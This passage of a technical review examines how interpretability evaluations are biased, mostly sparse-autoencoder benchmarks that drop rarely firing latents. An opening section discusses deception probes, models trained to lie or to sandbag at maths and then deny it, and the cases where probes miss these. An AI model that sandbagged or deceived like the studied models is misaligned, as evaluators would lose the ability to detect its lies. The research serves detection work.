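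The behaviour may be a trained reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. The behaviour may also be role-play. In one standard test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who has a motive to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its steady voice, as if writing fiction. A prompt can also change what the model believes. After Gemini was told in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so they doubt that its claim to be Qwen was a lie.

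Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by targeting *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes are false. These are easier to label when the truth appears earlier in the transcript, as it does in most of their training data. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda had already considered this approach and found that it helps only partly, because the evaluator still has to establish what the model believes. The approach also leaves out statements that are true but misleading.

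Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe scored an AUROC of only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it. They argue that the model did not believe it had this goal when they asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. If they are right, the low score reflects wrong labels. But an evaluator who explains a probe's misses this way needs evidence about the model's beliefs from another source. Hollinsworth and colleagues consulted a second method that reads activations.

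Cooney and colleagues verify a model's beliefs before testing any detector. They checked whether their fine-tuned models acted on the hidden belief in unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models did so in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. They acknowledge that this approach is circular, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore include only lies that some existing method can already expose. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing an agent's report with the record of what it did, and they make no claim about intent.

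### When nobody has elicited the behaviour

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 was not deceptive in any of the 472 runs with a clear judgment. If the judgments are correct and the runs are independent, the true rate of deception on such tasks is probably below about 0.6%. The rate could be higher in other situations, and these runs include no deceptive examples on which to measure a probe's recall for that model.

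Without positive examples, an evaluator can measure only a probe's false-alarm rate, which makes a low score hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying about a hidden goal, and a probe with a 2% false-alarm rate does not flag the model's denial. The chance that the model is lying falls to 0.6% if the probe's recall on such lies is 95%, falls to 5.4% if recall is 50%, and stays at 10% if recall is 2%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Recall on staged lies can suggest which figure is closest, but only if the unseen lies produce similar activations.

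A high probe score justifies a closer look, but it may have a harmless cause. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores on one such model, but on another their scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it was not. The probes also fired on harmless habits that the first team had trained into some models, such as using double negatives, and the second team found no clean way to correct for this.

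## Do exclusions change conclusions about dictionary size and architecture?

Researchers often choose an SAE's dictionary size and architecture by comparing benchmark scores. Exclusions can distort these comparisons more than they distort a single average, because the share of latents that an evaluator can score depends on the dictionary. Requiring a minimum number of firings excludes a larger share of the latents in a large dictionary than in a small one, so the error grows with dictionary size.

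Suppose that in two dictionaries, A and B, the scored latents average $g$ higher than the unscored ones would. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the evaluated shares, the error in B's reported lead over A is

$$(p_A - p_B)\,g$$

If 98% of a small dictionary's latents and 60% of a large one's pass the rule, and passing latents in each score on average only 0.10 higher than excluded ones, the exclusions add 0.038 to the large dictionary's lead. That is more than nine times the standard deviation of 0.004 that Chanin found between repeat runs.

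### How the evaluated share falls with size

For a dictionary of $n$ latents and an evaluation corpus of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{mean firings per latent} = \frac{T \times L0}{n}$$

On SAEBench's 2 million tokens, an L0 of 80 produces 160 million firings. That is about 39,000 firings per latent in a dictionary of 4,096 latents, 2,400 in one of 65,536, and 150 in one of about a million.

Most latents fire less often than the mean, because a few very active ones account for much of the total. We can estimate how many fall below a fixed minimum by assuming that firing frequencies are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 2 in their natural logarithms. The median latent then fires 0.135 times as often as the mean. The table uses two minimums: the 19 activating windows that SAEBench collects for each latent, and the 200 firings that Paulo and colleagues required in one set of experiments.

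| Latents in the dictionary | Mean firings | Median firings | Share below 19 | Share below 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 39,000 | 5,300 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 65,536 | 2,400 | 330 | 8% | 40% |
| 1,048,576 | 150 | 21 | 48% | 87% |

This distribution roughly fits the available counts. With an L0 of 50 and 10 million tokens, it implies that 7% of latents in a 16,000-latent dictionary and 32% in a 131,000-latent one fire fewer than 200 times. Paulo and colleagues found around 10% and 30%.

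Other data suggest a narrower spread. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured how quickly firing frequency falls between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Their slopes match a standard deviation of about 1.2. With that spread, almost no latents in the table's smallest dictionary would fire fewer than 200 times, compared with 7% in the middle one and 80% in the largest. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but they rise steeply with dictionary size under both estimates of the spread.

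An evaluator can avoid this by using more text for larger dictionaries. The million-latent dictionary would need 512 million tokens to match the mean firings per latent of the 4,096-latent one.

The same formula applies to sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with target L0 values from 20 to 640. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, each latent would fire on average about 600 times at the lowest L0 and 19,500 times at the highest. Under the lognormal assumption, 67% of latents would fire fewer than 200 times at the lowest L0, compared with 10% at the highest. They report that sparser dictionaries often score better on interpretability, but a minimum-firing rule would also exclude more latents from those dictionaries.

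Exclusions can also affect comparisons between architectures. An evaluator can set L0 exactly for a TopK SAE, but designs that penalise activations may miss the target L0. Two designs with the same target can therefore differ in the share of their latents that is evaluated.

### A ranking that reverses

In an invented comparison, dictionary A has 5% of its latents unscored and a scored mean of 0.80. Dictionary B has 50% unscored and a scored mean of 0.83. In both, the unscored latents would average 0.60 if scored.

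| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored share | 5% | 50% |
| Reported mean | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mean over all latents | 0.79 | 0.715 |
| Error in the reported mean | 0.01 | 0.115 |

B leads by 0.03 in the published scores but trails by 0.075 over all latents. If the unscored latents have the same mean in both dictionaries, B is really ahead only if that mean is above about 0.77. At 0.90, B's lead would be 0.06, twice what the benchmark reports. (Trimming, a method for comparing groups with unequal missing shares, can put limits on such a difference.)

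Exclusion can also hide a trend completely. Suppose latents with at least 200 firings average 0.80 in every dictionary, and rarer ones would average 0.60 if scored. Excluding the rarer ones gives a reported mean of 0.80 at every size. With the shares in the earlier table, the mean over all latents falls from 0.79 with 4,096 latents to 0.72 with 65,536 and 0.63 with a million.

The largest dictionary could still be the most useful, despite its low mean, to someone who wants as many well-explained latents as possible. About 134,000 of its latents would pass the rule, compared with 39,000 in the middle dictionary and 3,900 in the smallest. The smallest would be the best choice for someone who wants a randomly chosen latent to have a good explanation.

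### SAEBench's trends with width

Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging each design's results over L0 values from 40 to 200. Interpretability scores generally rose with width. Absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs, worsened with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Both trends also appeared in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 to a million latents.

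If rare latents would score lower than common ones, excluding them could produce some of the rise in interpretability with dictionary size. The possible effect is small up to 65,000 latents. If SAEBench drops latents with fewer than 19 firings, the lognormal assumption implies that 8% of a 65,000-latent dictionary is missing. Even if those latents would score 0.20 lower, the error would be only about 0.015. Under the same assumptions, the error would be almost 0.10 for a million latents, so exclusion could distort the trend much more in the largest dictionaries. If rare latents would instead score higher, exclusion hides part of the improvement.

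The test may also get easier as latents become rarer, because ten of SAEBench's 14 test windows, each 21 tokens long, come from random positions. With 4,096 latents and an L0 of 80, a latent of average frequency would fire in about a third of random windows if its firings were independent. A judge that always answered "inactive" would score 0.47 on that latent. With 65,536 latents and the same L0, the average latent would fire in fewer than 3% of random windows, and the same judge would score 0.70. Most latents fire less often than the average, so the effect on a typical latent is smaller, but it still favours wide dictionaries.

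Gao and colleagues warn that a related problem, overly broad explanations, gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Scoring every latent would not remove either problem.

The evaluator's exclusions are less likely to distort the absorption trend, because every dictionary for the same layer is tested on the same tokens. Dead latents could still hide absorption, because a latent that never fires cannot fire in place of another. If larger dictionaries have more dead latents, the true effect of dictionary size on absorption is probably stronger than the measured effect.

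In SAEBench's test of removing spurious correlations, scores fell with width for most designs. The standard version switches off only 20 latents, which is 0.5% of a 4,096-latent dictionary but 0.03% of a 65,536-latent one, so Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5 to 500 latents switched off. Most designs still did worse at 65,000 latents than at 16,000, although ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs improved. The fixed number of latents therefore doesn't explain the whole decline. The interpretability score could be checked in a similar way, by recalculating it with several minimum firing counts or with more text for the larger dictionaries.

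### The ReLU result that reversed

Dead latents appear to have reversed one of SAEBench's published conclusions about architecture. In the first release, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that optimising for accurate reconstruction at a given sparsity had led researchers to adopt designs that made absorption significantly worse.

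In the March 2025 release, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. After some inspection, Karvonen and colleagues attributed this result to a high percentage of dead latents. They then retrained the ReLU SAEs with a better method from Anthropic.

A dictionary with many dead latents is effectively a smaller one. If 75% of the latents in a 65,536-latent ReLU SAE are dead, it has 16,384 working latents. Suppose absorption is 0.10 with 16,384 live latents and 0.25 with 65,536, regardless of architecture. Comparing this ReLU SAE with a TopK SAE whose 65,536 latents are all live would then make ReLU look much better, although the two architectures are equally good.

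Averaging over live latents only would not have prevented the mistake, because the absorption score is an average over tokens. Readers needed to know the share of dead latents in each dictionary. The December post mentioned that the ReLU SAEs had many dead latents, but described this as something to improve in later training, not as a reason to doubt the absorption result.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the absorption metric also changed between the releases. The December version counted a token only if the main latents for its first letter failed to detect it and another latent supplied at least 40% of the letter signal. The March version also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents supply the signal together. Karvonen and colleagues standardised other training settings at the same time. Applying one version of the metric to both sets of ReLU SAEs would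 show how much of the reversal came from training. Comparing designs with equal numbers of live latents would then test whether dead latents were the cause.

### Gao and colleagues' improvements with size

Gao and colleagues found that their quality measures generally improved as the number of latents increased. How much exclusions could distort each trend depends on what the measure covers.

| Measure | What counts towards it | Could leaving out latents produce the improvement? |
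|---|---|---|
| The model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations | The whole dictionary | No |
| Best one-latent probe for each of 61 tasks | At most 61 latents | Not through a firing minimum |
| Explanations made of short token patterns | Latents that fire | Yes, in part |
| How narrowly a latent affects the model's output | Latents active at the tested tokens | Unlikely |
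| The model's loss when values predicted from explanations replace the latents' activations | The whole dictionary | No |

The two loss measures avoid the problem because they test the whole dictionary together. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and the loss reflects what is missing. In the last measure, a poorly explained latent also raises the loss. Each latent affects the result according to how much it matters to the model's predictions, so rare latents have little effect, but the evaluator doesn't have to remove them.

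The probe measure selects latents in another way, by keeping only the best one for each task. This favors a larger dictionary even if its latents are no better on average. If scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the best of 4,096 would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 65,536 about 4.3. A higher score may still be a real improvement for someone who wants to find one latent for a known concept, but it is weak evidence about the typical latent.

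Pattern explanations are the most vulnerable to the exclusion of dead latents, because a latent that never fires provides no text from which to build an explanation. The size of the effect depends on how the SAE was trained. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary had 7% dead latents, but the share reached 90% in experiments without their precautions. If the missing latents would have scored 0.30 lower than the others, excluding them raises the average score by about 0.02 at 7% and 0.27 at 90%. If they can never fire, they have no score, and they mainly make the dictionary smaller than its stated size.

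Very active latents can also distort this measure in favour of small dictionaries. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents with 512 active on each token, many latents fire so often that even a trivial explanation predicts them well.

### Dead latents and missing concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported the largest documented differences in the share of dead latents in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which they trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted latents as dead using the same 10-million-token rule that Gao and colleagues adopted.

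| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as large as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. Plotting quality against stated size would therefore understate how much each additional live latent contributes.

Templeton and colleagues also tested which concepts the dictionaries had captured, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt ending in the concept's name and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater checked whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

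Concepts that were common in the training data usually had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. Larger dictionaries captured rarer concepts. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. After adjustment for the number of live latents, the relationship between a concept's frequency and its chance of having a latent was nearly the same in all three.

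A minimum-firing rule cannot have produced this result, because the test starts from a list of concepts and counts any concept without a latent as missing. The test can still overlook some latents. A rare latent provides fewer examples for its explanation, so the rater may not recognise the concept, and the rater never sees latents outside the top five. The test could therefore exaggerate how strongly recovery depends on frequency. The researchers also chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names, and such concepts may be easier to capture than others.

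Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The missing boroughs do not lower a mean interpretability score, because it averages only over latents the dictionary has. The dictionary may still carry some information about these boroughs, since several broader latents can together identify a place.

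The frequency threshold also casts doubt on the count of dead latents. A latent that fired once per 12 million tokens would have a 43% chance of never firing in a 10-million-token sample. Some of the latents that Templeton and colleagues counted as dead may represent rare concepts. They estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents. A latent that fired only on that concept would have a 99% chance of being counted as dead in the same sample.

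Even without exclusions, a mean over latents weights concepts differently as dictionaries grow. San Francisco had one latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest, so a mean that weights every latent equally counts it eleven times in the largest dictionary instead of once. The mean could rise because easily explained concepts split into more latents, even if each concept's score stayed the same.

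### When more latents find few new features

Michaud and colleagues examine how far this splitting could go. They model SAE training as a choice of how many latents to spend on each true feature. If feature $i$ is present on a share $f_i$ of inputs and gets $n_i$ latents, the best SAE of size $N$ minimises

$$\sum_i f_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

$L_i(n_i)$ is the remaining loss on feature $i$. In the simplest case, one latent captures a feature completely. It is then best to use one latent for each of the $N$ most common features, so larger dictionaries add features in order of frequency. This matches the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet.

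Some features may have several dimensions, like a set of points on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call these *feature manifolds*. An SAE can keep reducing its loss on a feature manifold by adding latents that each cover a smaller part of it. Those latents are then unavailable for rarer features.

The outcome depends on two rates. Assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each manifold is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number found is proportional to

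$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents would learn only about five times as many features. In one simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, so about 97% of its latents went to that one manifold.

In such a dictionary, a latent could be rare even though its feature is common. If the manifold were present on 10% of tokens and one of its 97 million latents fired each time, each of those latents would fire about once in a billion tokens. An evaluator using 10 million tokens would mistake nearly all of them for dead. But scoring them all would not help determine how many different features the dictionary contains, because the mean score would mostly describe one feature.

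Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs behave this way. When they let a simulated feature vary in strength as well as direction, which they consider more realistic, extra latents soon stopped helping, and the SAE used only about two latents per dimension of the feature. They also searched Gemma Scope dictionaries for the tightly packed directions that such crowding should produce, and found few.

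Their estimate of $\alpha$ is uncertain too. They found that firing frequency falls with rank by exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and they read these as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1 + \alpha$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and put the dictionaries in the regime where the number of features keeps pace with the number of latents. Under either reading, absorption and splitting make latent frequencies an imperfect guide to the frequencies of true features.

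### Similar scores for trained and random models

Interpretability scores would not measure what a model has learned even if coverage were complete. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they gave trained models random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

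They sampled 100 latents per SAE and scored them by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The random models scored far closer to the trained models than to the control, which was near chance. The trained models had a clearer advantage at the smallest sizes, which narrowed as the models grew.

Unequal exclusion could hide some of the difference between the trained and random models if different latents went unscored in each. The samples are also small. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two means of 100 latents has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. But the similarity can be explained without selection. The random models' latents tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which are easy to describe, so a judge can accurately predict when these latents activate even though the model has learned nothing.

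Latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers in the trained models but not in the random ones. Heap and colleagues see this as a sign of more abstract features, which the average score does not reflect. A benchmark that scored every latent would have the same problem.

Heap and colleagues' scores also rose with model size, for both trained and random models. They made each dictionary 64 times as wide as the model's activation vector, so larger models also had larger dictionaries. They suggest that latents in larger SAEs are more specific, which makes the judge's task easier. But every dictionary had 32 latents active per token, so the average latent fired less often in larger dictionaries, and a rule excluding latents that rarely fire could have added to the trend.

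Tests with labelled concepts separate trained from random models better than automated interpretability does. When Karvonen and colleagues compared trained and random versions of Pythia-1B, the trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability but much higher on sparse probing. Part of the probing advantage comes from the model itself, since probes on the raw activations were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one. But the random model's SAEs did about as well as, or worse than, individual coordinates of its activations, so they had not isolated the labelled concepts.

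## What do tests with known true features show about the missing ones?

Researchers can count the true features an SAE has missed in artificial data, but not in a language model. SAEs in these artificial tests mostly miss the rare features, and an SAE's performance on common features poorly predicts its performance on rare ones.

### How SynthSAEBench works

*SynthSAEBench* defines 16,384 true features as directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Each artificial activation vector is a sum of the features that fire on that sample:

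$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $c_i$ is its strength (zero unless the feature fires), and $b$ is a constant offset. Firing frequencies follow a power law, from 40% of samples down to 0.05%, and an average of 34 features fire at once. To imitate the hierarchy of real concepts, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and features with the same parent never fire together. Firings are also weakly correlated in other ways. Directions overlap because the space is crowded, and the cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

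The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, since real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than the model has features. One ground-truth measure pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs whose directions are most similar overall, and averages the similarity:

$$\text{direction match} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

$L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, and $w_j$ the direction of latent $j$. The other measure is the average F1 score over latents, with each latent used as a detector for the feature it most resembles.

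Both measures leave out features that no latent matches. With 4,096 latents, direction match averages over 4,096 pairs and excludes the other 12,288 features. Chanin built a dictionary from the exact directions and activations of the 4,096 most frequent features. It scores 1.0 on both measures, although it lacks three-quarters of the features. If each missing feature counted as zero, the dictionary's direction match would be 0.25.

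The best SAEs reached a mean F1 of about 0.88 on *SynthSAEBench*. Logistic-regression probes trained directly on the activations reached 0.974, but that figure covers only the 4,096 most frequent features.

### Which features go missing?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on data with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the feature's.

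When all 3,200 features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token. It recovered only three features but explained about 67% of the variance. In a second test, feature frequencies ranged from one in 16 samples to one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

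A few common features can account for much of the activity that an SAE has to reconstruct. If the recovered features were exactly the most frequent ones, the top 7% to 9% would account for 50% to 59% of all firings, and the top 43% for 99%. Requiring at least 200 firings in 10 million samples would exclude about 19% of the true features, even from a perfect dictionary. The SAE in this experiment therefore failed to learn many more features than a firing minimum would remove.

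In Michaud and colleagues' scaling model, an SAE leaves out rare features because it has too few latents. That cannot explain these results, because each SAE had a latent for every feature. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, offer an explanation based on training speed. A feature affects an SAE's decoder only on samples where it fires, so under plain gradient descent the error in its direction shrinks as

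$$\text{error}(t) = \text{error}(0)\, e^{-\eta p t}$$

where $p$ is the firing frequency, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time. By this formula, the rarest feature in *SynthSAEBench* takes 800 times as long to learn as the most common. The formula assumes that the feature doesn't overlap with others and that the SAE already detects when it fires. Adam, a common optimiser for SAEs, narrows the difference in speed but doesn't remove it.

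Vafaii and colleagues designed BeFOND, a method that rescales the updates to compensate for rarity. They gave it one latent for each of the 16,384 features and measured F1 separately for the rarest quarter. It beat every baseline on those features and on the overall averages. BeFOND also calculates activations in repeated steps instead of a single pass, so the rescaling may not explain the whole gain.

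As with Klotz and colleagues' bird attributes, F1 is lower for rarer features even if the detector is equally good. A latent that detects 90% of a feature's firings and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gets an F1 of 0.94 if the feature fires on 10% of samples, but only 0.46 if it fires on 0.05%. Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate separately would show whether a rare feature's latent is a worse detector.

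### When frequencies become more uneven

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of true features and how unevenly they fire. They made the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, so all features are equally frequent when $\beta$ is 0. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the most common of 12,288 features fires 111 times as often as the rarest. Each sample had 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active features. The table shows the mean similarity between the true directions and the SAE's directions after one-to-one matching.

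| $\beta$ | ReLU, 3,072 features | ReLU, 12,288 features | TopK, 3,072 features | TopK, 12,288 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

With 3,072 features, recovery falls as feature frequencies become more uneven, but with 12,288, TopK's score rises from 0.18 to 0.36. Random directions would score around 0.15 here, so TopK recovered almost nothing when all features were equally common. Unevenness probably raises the average by making some features common enough to learn, even though the rare ones are still missing.

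Choi and colleagues got near-perfect recovery in all 16 of their settings by optimising the activations separately for each sample, so the missing features were recoverable from the data.

Recovery percentages also depend on the rule for matching latents to features, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Korznikov and colleagues let one latent match several features and require a similarity of 0.8. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) requires one-to-one matches but accepts a similarity of 0.7. It reports recovery separately for rare and frequent features and for strong and weak ones. However, the rare features in this test fire on 2% of samples, 40 times as often as the rarest in *SynthSAEBench*.

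### Chanin's tests inside and outside the dictionary's range

Chanin used the same artificial data to check whether benchmark scores track the true quality of a dictionary. The audit covered 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, from five designs, each at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin counted the 4,096 most frequent features as inside the SAEs' range and the other 12,288 as outside it.

The audit rebuilt three SAEBench tests on these features. Each of the 92 probing tasks was to detect whether a feature, or a combination of two or three features, was firing. Targeted probe perturbation used 60 groups of four features with the same parent. Spurious correlation removal used 9 to 12 pairs of features, depending on the random seed. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and the two ground-truth measures.

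| Test | Latents used or switched off | Direction match, inside | Direction match, outside | F1, inside | F1, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.31 | −0.35 |
| | 4 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.46 | −0.58 |
| | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.22 | −0.37 |
| Probing, combinations | 1 | 0.48 | −0.29 | 0.47 | −0.25 |
| | 4 | 0.68 | −0.41 | 0.37 | −0.53 |
| | 16 | 0.87 | −0.22 | 0.51 | −0.53 |
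| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 | −0.69 | −0.03 |
| | 100 | 0.46 | 0.75 | −0.57 | 0.36 |
| | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 | −0.49 | 0.25 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | Not tested | 0.41 | Not tested |
| | 100 | −0.15 | Not tested | −0.34 | Not tested |
| | 500 | −0.64 | Not tested | −0.42 | Not tested |

Dictionaries with better direction match also get better probing scores inside the range, but the correlation is weak or negative outside it. Chanin counts this as a success, because a benchmark shouldn't reward an SAE for features it doesn't track. However, it also suggests that a ranking based on common concepts may not hold for rare ones.

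Some of the weak correlations may be noise. With 35 SAEs, a correlation between about −0.33 and 0.33 is hard to distinguish from zero. The tasks also draw on a pool of 60,000 samples, so a feature that fires 0.05% of the time has only about 30 positive examples.

The other two tests did worse. Targeted probe perturbation tracked direction match better on features outside the range than on those inside it. Spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at its standard setting of 10 latents.

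Rare features could not be used as a control for spurious correlation removal, because the test needs samples in which both features of a pair fire. Chanin required at least 100 samples for each of the four combinations of the two features being present or absent. Features outside the range never fired together in as many as 100 samples, even when one side of the pair counted as present if either of two rare features fired.

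More data could have removed this exclusion. If each side of the pair appears independently in 0.4% of samples, both appear together in about one sample in 60,000. Collecting 100 such samples would require generating about 6 million samples, which *SynthSAEBench* can do in 21 seconds.

### How large must a bias be to matter?

Automated interpretability needs text to explain, so Chanin could not test it on artificial features. On a real dictionary of 65,000 latents, the mean score was 0.839. Given the standard deviation of 0.004 between repeat runs, two dictionaries scored once each would need to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable:

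$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the multiplier for 95% confidence with only five runs.

Selection can easily cause an error of that size. Excluding 30% of latents inflates the mean score by 0.016 if the excluded latents score, on average, 0.053 lower than the rest. If only 10% are excluded, the difference must be 0.16.

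Chanin's five-run mean scores for two Gemma Scope dictionaries were 0.820 for the one with 16,000 latents and 0.839 for the one with 65,000. If latents that fire fewer than 19 times would score 0.20 lower than the rest, leaving them out would raise the larger dictionary's score by about 0.015, which could account for most of the 0.019 difference.

The useful range of the score is also narrow. In a smaller test with 200 latents per run, a trained dictionary scored 0.790, and one with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.694. An error of 0.05 would be about half the difference between these scores. Shuffling the trained dictionary's decoder directions left the score at 0.790, because the score depends only on when latents fire.

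Korznikov and colleagues found something similar when they kept a BatchTopK SAE's directions close to their random starting values throughout training. It scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. At most 1% of latents were dead in the dictionaries for which they report dead latents, so excluding them could shift a mean by no more than 0.01. Even an average over every latent would therefore not show how many true features a dictionary had recovered.

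### What carries over to language models

The tendency to miss rare features also appears in real models, as Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The percentages from synthetic tests are less likely to hold for real models, because they depend on how the experimenter generated the data.

One such choice is how often features fire. The rarest feature in *SynthSAEBench* fires once in 2,000 samples, while the average latent in a 65,000-latent dictionary with an L0 of 50 fires once in 1,300 tokens. The artificial data therefore has no features that would count as very rare in a language model. Chanin tested versions with different firing rates, using nine SAEs, including controls, for each. The correlation between direction match and probing scores for single features outside the range was 0.13 when features fired half as often and 0.73 when they fired 1.5 times as often. Common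 latents may carry usable information about rarer features only if those features fire often enough.

With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the typical similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour is about 0.36, more than twice the figure for *SynthSAEBench*. This crowding may also be part of why Korznikov and colleagues found such low recovery. Their features also fire independently. They argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder, but they don't know which correlations would be realistic. TopK's advantage in their artificial data did not carry over to real activations, where versions with frozen random parts again came close to the fully trained version.

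All these tests assume that features are fixed directions that add together. *SynthSAEBench* presents this as the best case for SAEs, since a design that fails when the assumption holds is unlikely to work when it doesn't. Failing these tests is therefore a good reason to distrust a design, but the results don't show how many features are missing from a language model's dictionary.

Board games are a middle ground between artificial data and language. In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tested SAEs on models of chess and Othello, an experiment that Chanin compares to tests on artificial data. Researchers know the state of the board at every move, so they can check whether a statement such as "there is a knight on F3" is true. The activations come from a trained model instead of a formula, but researchers still choose which facts to test, and the model may represent the board in other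 terms.

Researchers can also check, without a list of true features, whether SAEs trained from different random starts learn the same directions. Across Choi and colleagues' artificial settings, this agreement correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. High agreement is encouraging, but it can't identify features that every run misses.

### Measuring the bias of a selection rule directly

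Artificial data would also allow a direct test of a published selection rule. The experiment could work as follows.

1. Train SAEs of several sizes on the artificial data.
2. Run each SAE on a small evaluation sample and apply the rule, such as a minimum of 19 firings.
3. Score every latent, including those that failed, by F1 on a much larger sample.
4. Subtract the mean over all latents from the mean over those that passed. The difference is the selection error.
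5. Repeat the calculation for each size and design, to see whether the rule changes their ranking.

The large sample in step 3 solves the positivity problem, because every latent that fires there gets a score, even if it failed the rule. The sample in step 2 has to be small enough for the rule to exclude some latents. The rarest feature in *SynthSAEBench* would fire about 1,000 times in 2 million samples, the number of tokens SAEBench uses, so a dictionary that tracked the features accurately would lose no latents. With 20,000 samples, that feature would fire about ten times and its latent would fail the rule. Alternatively, the experimenter could keep the 2 million samples and add rarer features.

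Suppose 3,000 of an SAE's 4,096 latents pass with a mean F1 of 0.85, and the other 1,096 have a mean of 0.60. The reported mean is 0.85, but the mean over the whole dictionary is 0.78, so the selection error is 0.07. If each latent matches a different feature and unmatched features score zero, the mean over all 16,384 true features is 0.20.

The result would still be a bias in F1, and the bias in an interpretability score could be larger or smaller.

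## How can the bias be bounded or corrected?

In a real language model, an evaluator has to estimate the bias from the latents that have scores. Some methods give a range for the mean over all latents and require almost no assumptions about the missing scores, while others give a single estimate but need stronger assumptions about why scores are missing.

### Worst-case bounds

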